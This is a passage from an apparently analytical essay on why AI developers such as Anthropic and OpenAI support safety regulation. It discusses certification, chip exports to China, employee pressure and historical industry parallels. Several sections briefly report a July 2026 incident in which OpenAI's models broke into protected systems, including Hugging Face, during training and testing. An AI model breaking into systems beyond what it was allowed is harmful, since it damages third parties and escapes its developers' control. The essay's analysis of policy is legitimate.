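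The second half of the prediction is still untested, because by the end of November Trahan had published only a summary of her version, which would set a federal floor and leave state laws in place. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". If OpenAI opposes a strict bill only because it leaves state laws in place, it cares more about uniform rules than that statement suggests. Anthropic has less reason to object to a floor, since it asked Congress not to block state laws without a rigorous federal law.

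### Certification and trust

Aircraft makers wanted federal inspectors because inspections would reassure passengers, and Amodei cites the FAA as a model for AI. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

OpenAI makes the commercial argument more openly. Lehane wrote that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions do not trust AI enough to adopt it. But he cited no lost sales, and the evidence of public distrust comes mostly from polls. In a survey that Hendrix reports, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

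Customers may also need this reassurance less than air passengers did. A badly built plane endangered the passengers on board, but a company can be happy with an AI model that somebody else uses to attack a hospital. Certification may therefore matter more to voters and investors than to customers. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that OpenAI's August request could help reassure investors.

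Open-model companies offer customers a different kind of assurance: customers can examine the model themselves. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Aircraft inspectors had an easier task in 1927 because the government could specify how much load a wing had to withstand.

### Chip exports and foreign competitors

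Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. It also wants action against smuggling and large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. These measures would raise rivals' costs by making it harder for Chinese companies to build competing models, but they would not make those companies follow American safety rules.

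Amodei gives a military reason for them. He fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for conquest or repression. He also wants safety testing to be global and thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because that would protect China too.

OpenAI argued in 2025 that Chinese developers would benefit if conflicting state laws slowed their American competitors, and it has since warned about distillation. In September 2026 Lehane called for compatible international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Both companies therefore fit the prediction, though Anthropic puts more emphasis on denying chips to China and OpenAI on common standards.

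Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Most proposed AI safety laws would not bind it because it is a chipmaker, but it loses customers under export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Chinese open models "excellent" (Fortune, 2026). In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. By December 2026 congressional leaders of both parties wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

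Anthropic has also been subject to national security controls. On 12 June 2026, within days of Amodei's call for binding rules, the Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

### Belief, staff pressure and the July incidents

Sincere belief is a better explanation for Anthropic than for the other companies. Anthropic opposed a moratorium that would have freed it from most state AI laws and a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits. In June 2026, while the White House was asking for minimal regulation, Anthropic proposed a federal agency with the power to block Anthropic's own models. A company trying only to avoid something worse would have had little reason to propose such an agency.

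Anthropic could still profit from a reputation for safety. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei promised substantial money to promote Anthropic's proposals, which shows commitment but is consistent with either concern about safety or commercial interest. OpenAI's beliefs are harder to infer because its positions changed so much and its president funded a campaign against state AI laws.

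Employees have tried to influence their companies too. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it. Staff may have had more influence in private, especially if they could threaten to join a competitor, but there is little public evidence of this.

The July 2026 security incident explains more of OpenAI's change. OpenAI had already praised state audit laws in mid-July, but its later requests closely matched what had gone wrong. Its August request to California covered break-ins during training and testing, and in September Lehane proposed that developers notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of problem it had just had.

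The break-in and self-interest may both have contributed to OpenAI's support for regulation. After the break-in, OpenAI had to spend more on safeguards anyway, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than before. It also had a damaged reputation to repair, as Philip Morris did when it came to support regulation. Lehane attributed OpenAI's position to a sharp advance in AI capabilities, which had also occurred.

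### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

AI developers are competing to build products that they warn the public could be catastrophic. By contrast, DuPont and the carmakers spent years playing down the harm their products did, and Philip Morris sought regulation only after decades of research had shown that cigarettes kill. The nearest precedent is the nuclear industry, whose executives warned Congress about ruinous accidents to get a liability cap. Andreessen suspects that AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important. But using warnings as advertising is risky, because they also give voters and legislators a reason to restrict the product.

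DuPont could also replace CFCs with another product for the same refrigerators, but AI developers have no safe substitute to sell. A closed model may be easier to control than an open one, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. A strict enough rule would delay the developers' main product, and Lehane accepts that safety may require slowing or stopping development. Support for the strictest proposals is therefore harder to explain as an attempt to create a market for a replacement.

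The danger is also changing faster than in the earlier cases. Whooping-cough vaccine had been in use for decades before Congress limited lawsuits over it, and scientists could measure how CFCs affected ozone. AI developers are asking for rules on models that do not exist yet. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposed displacing state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Companies' positions can also change quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed California bills it had earlier declined to support, so judging its motives by its 2025 statements would have led to a different conclusion.
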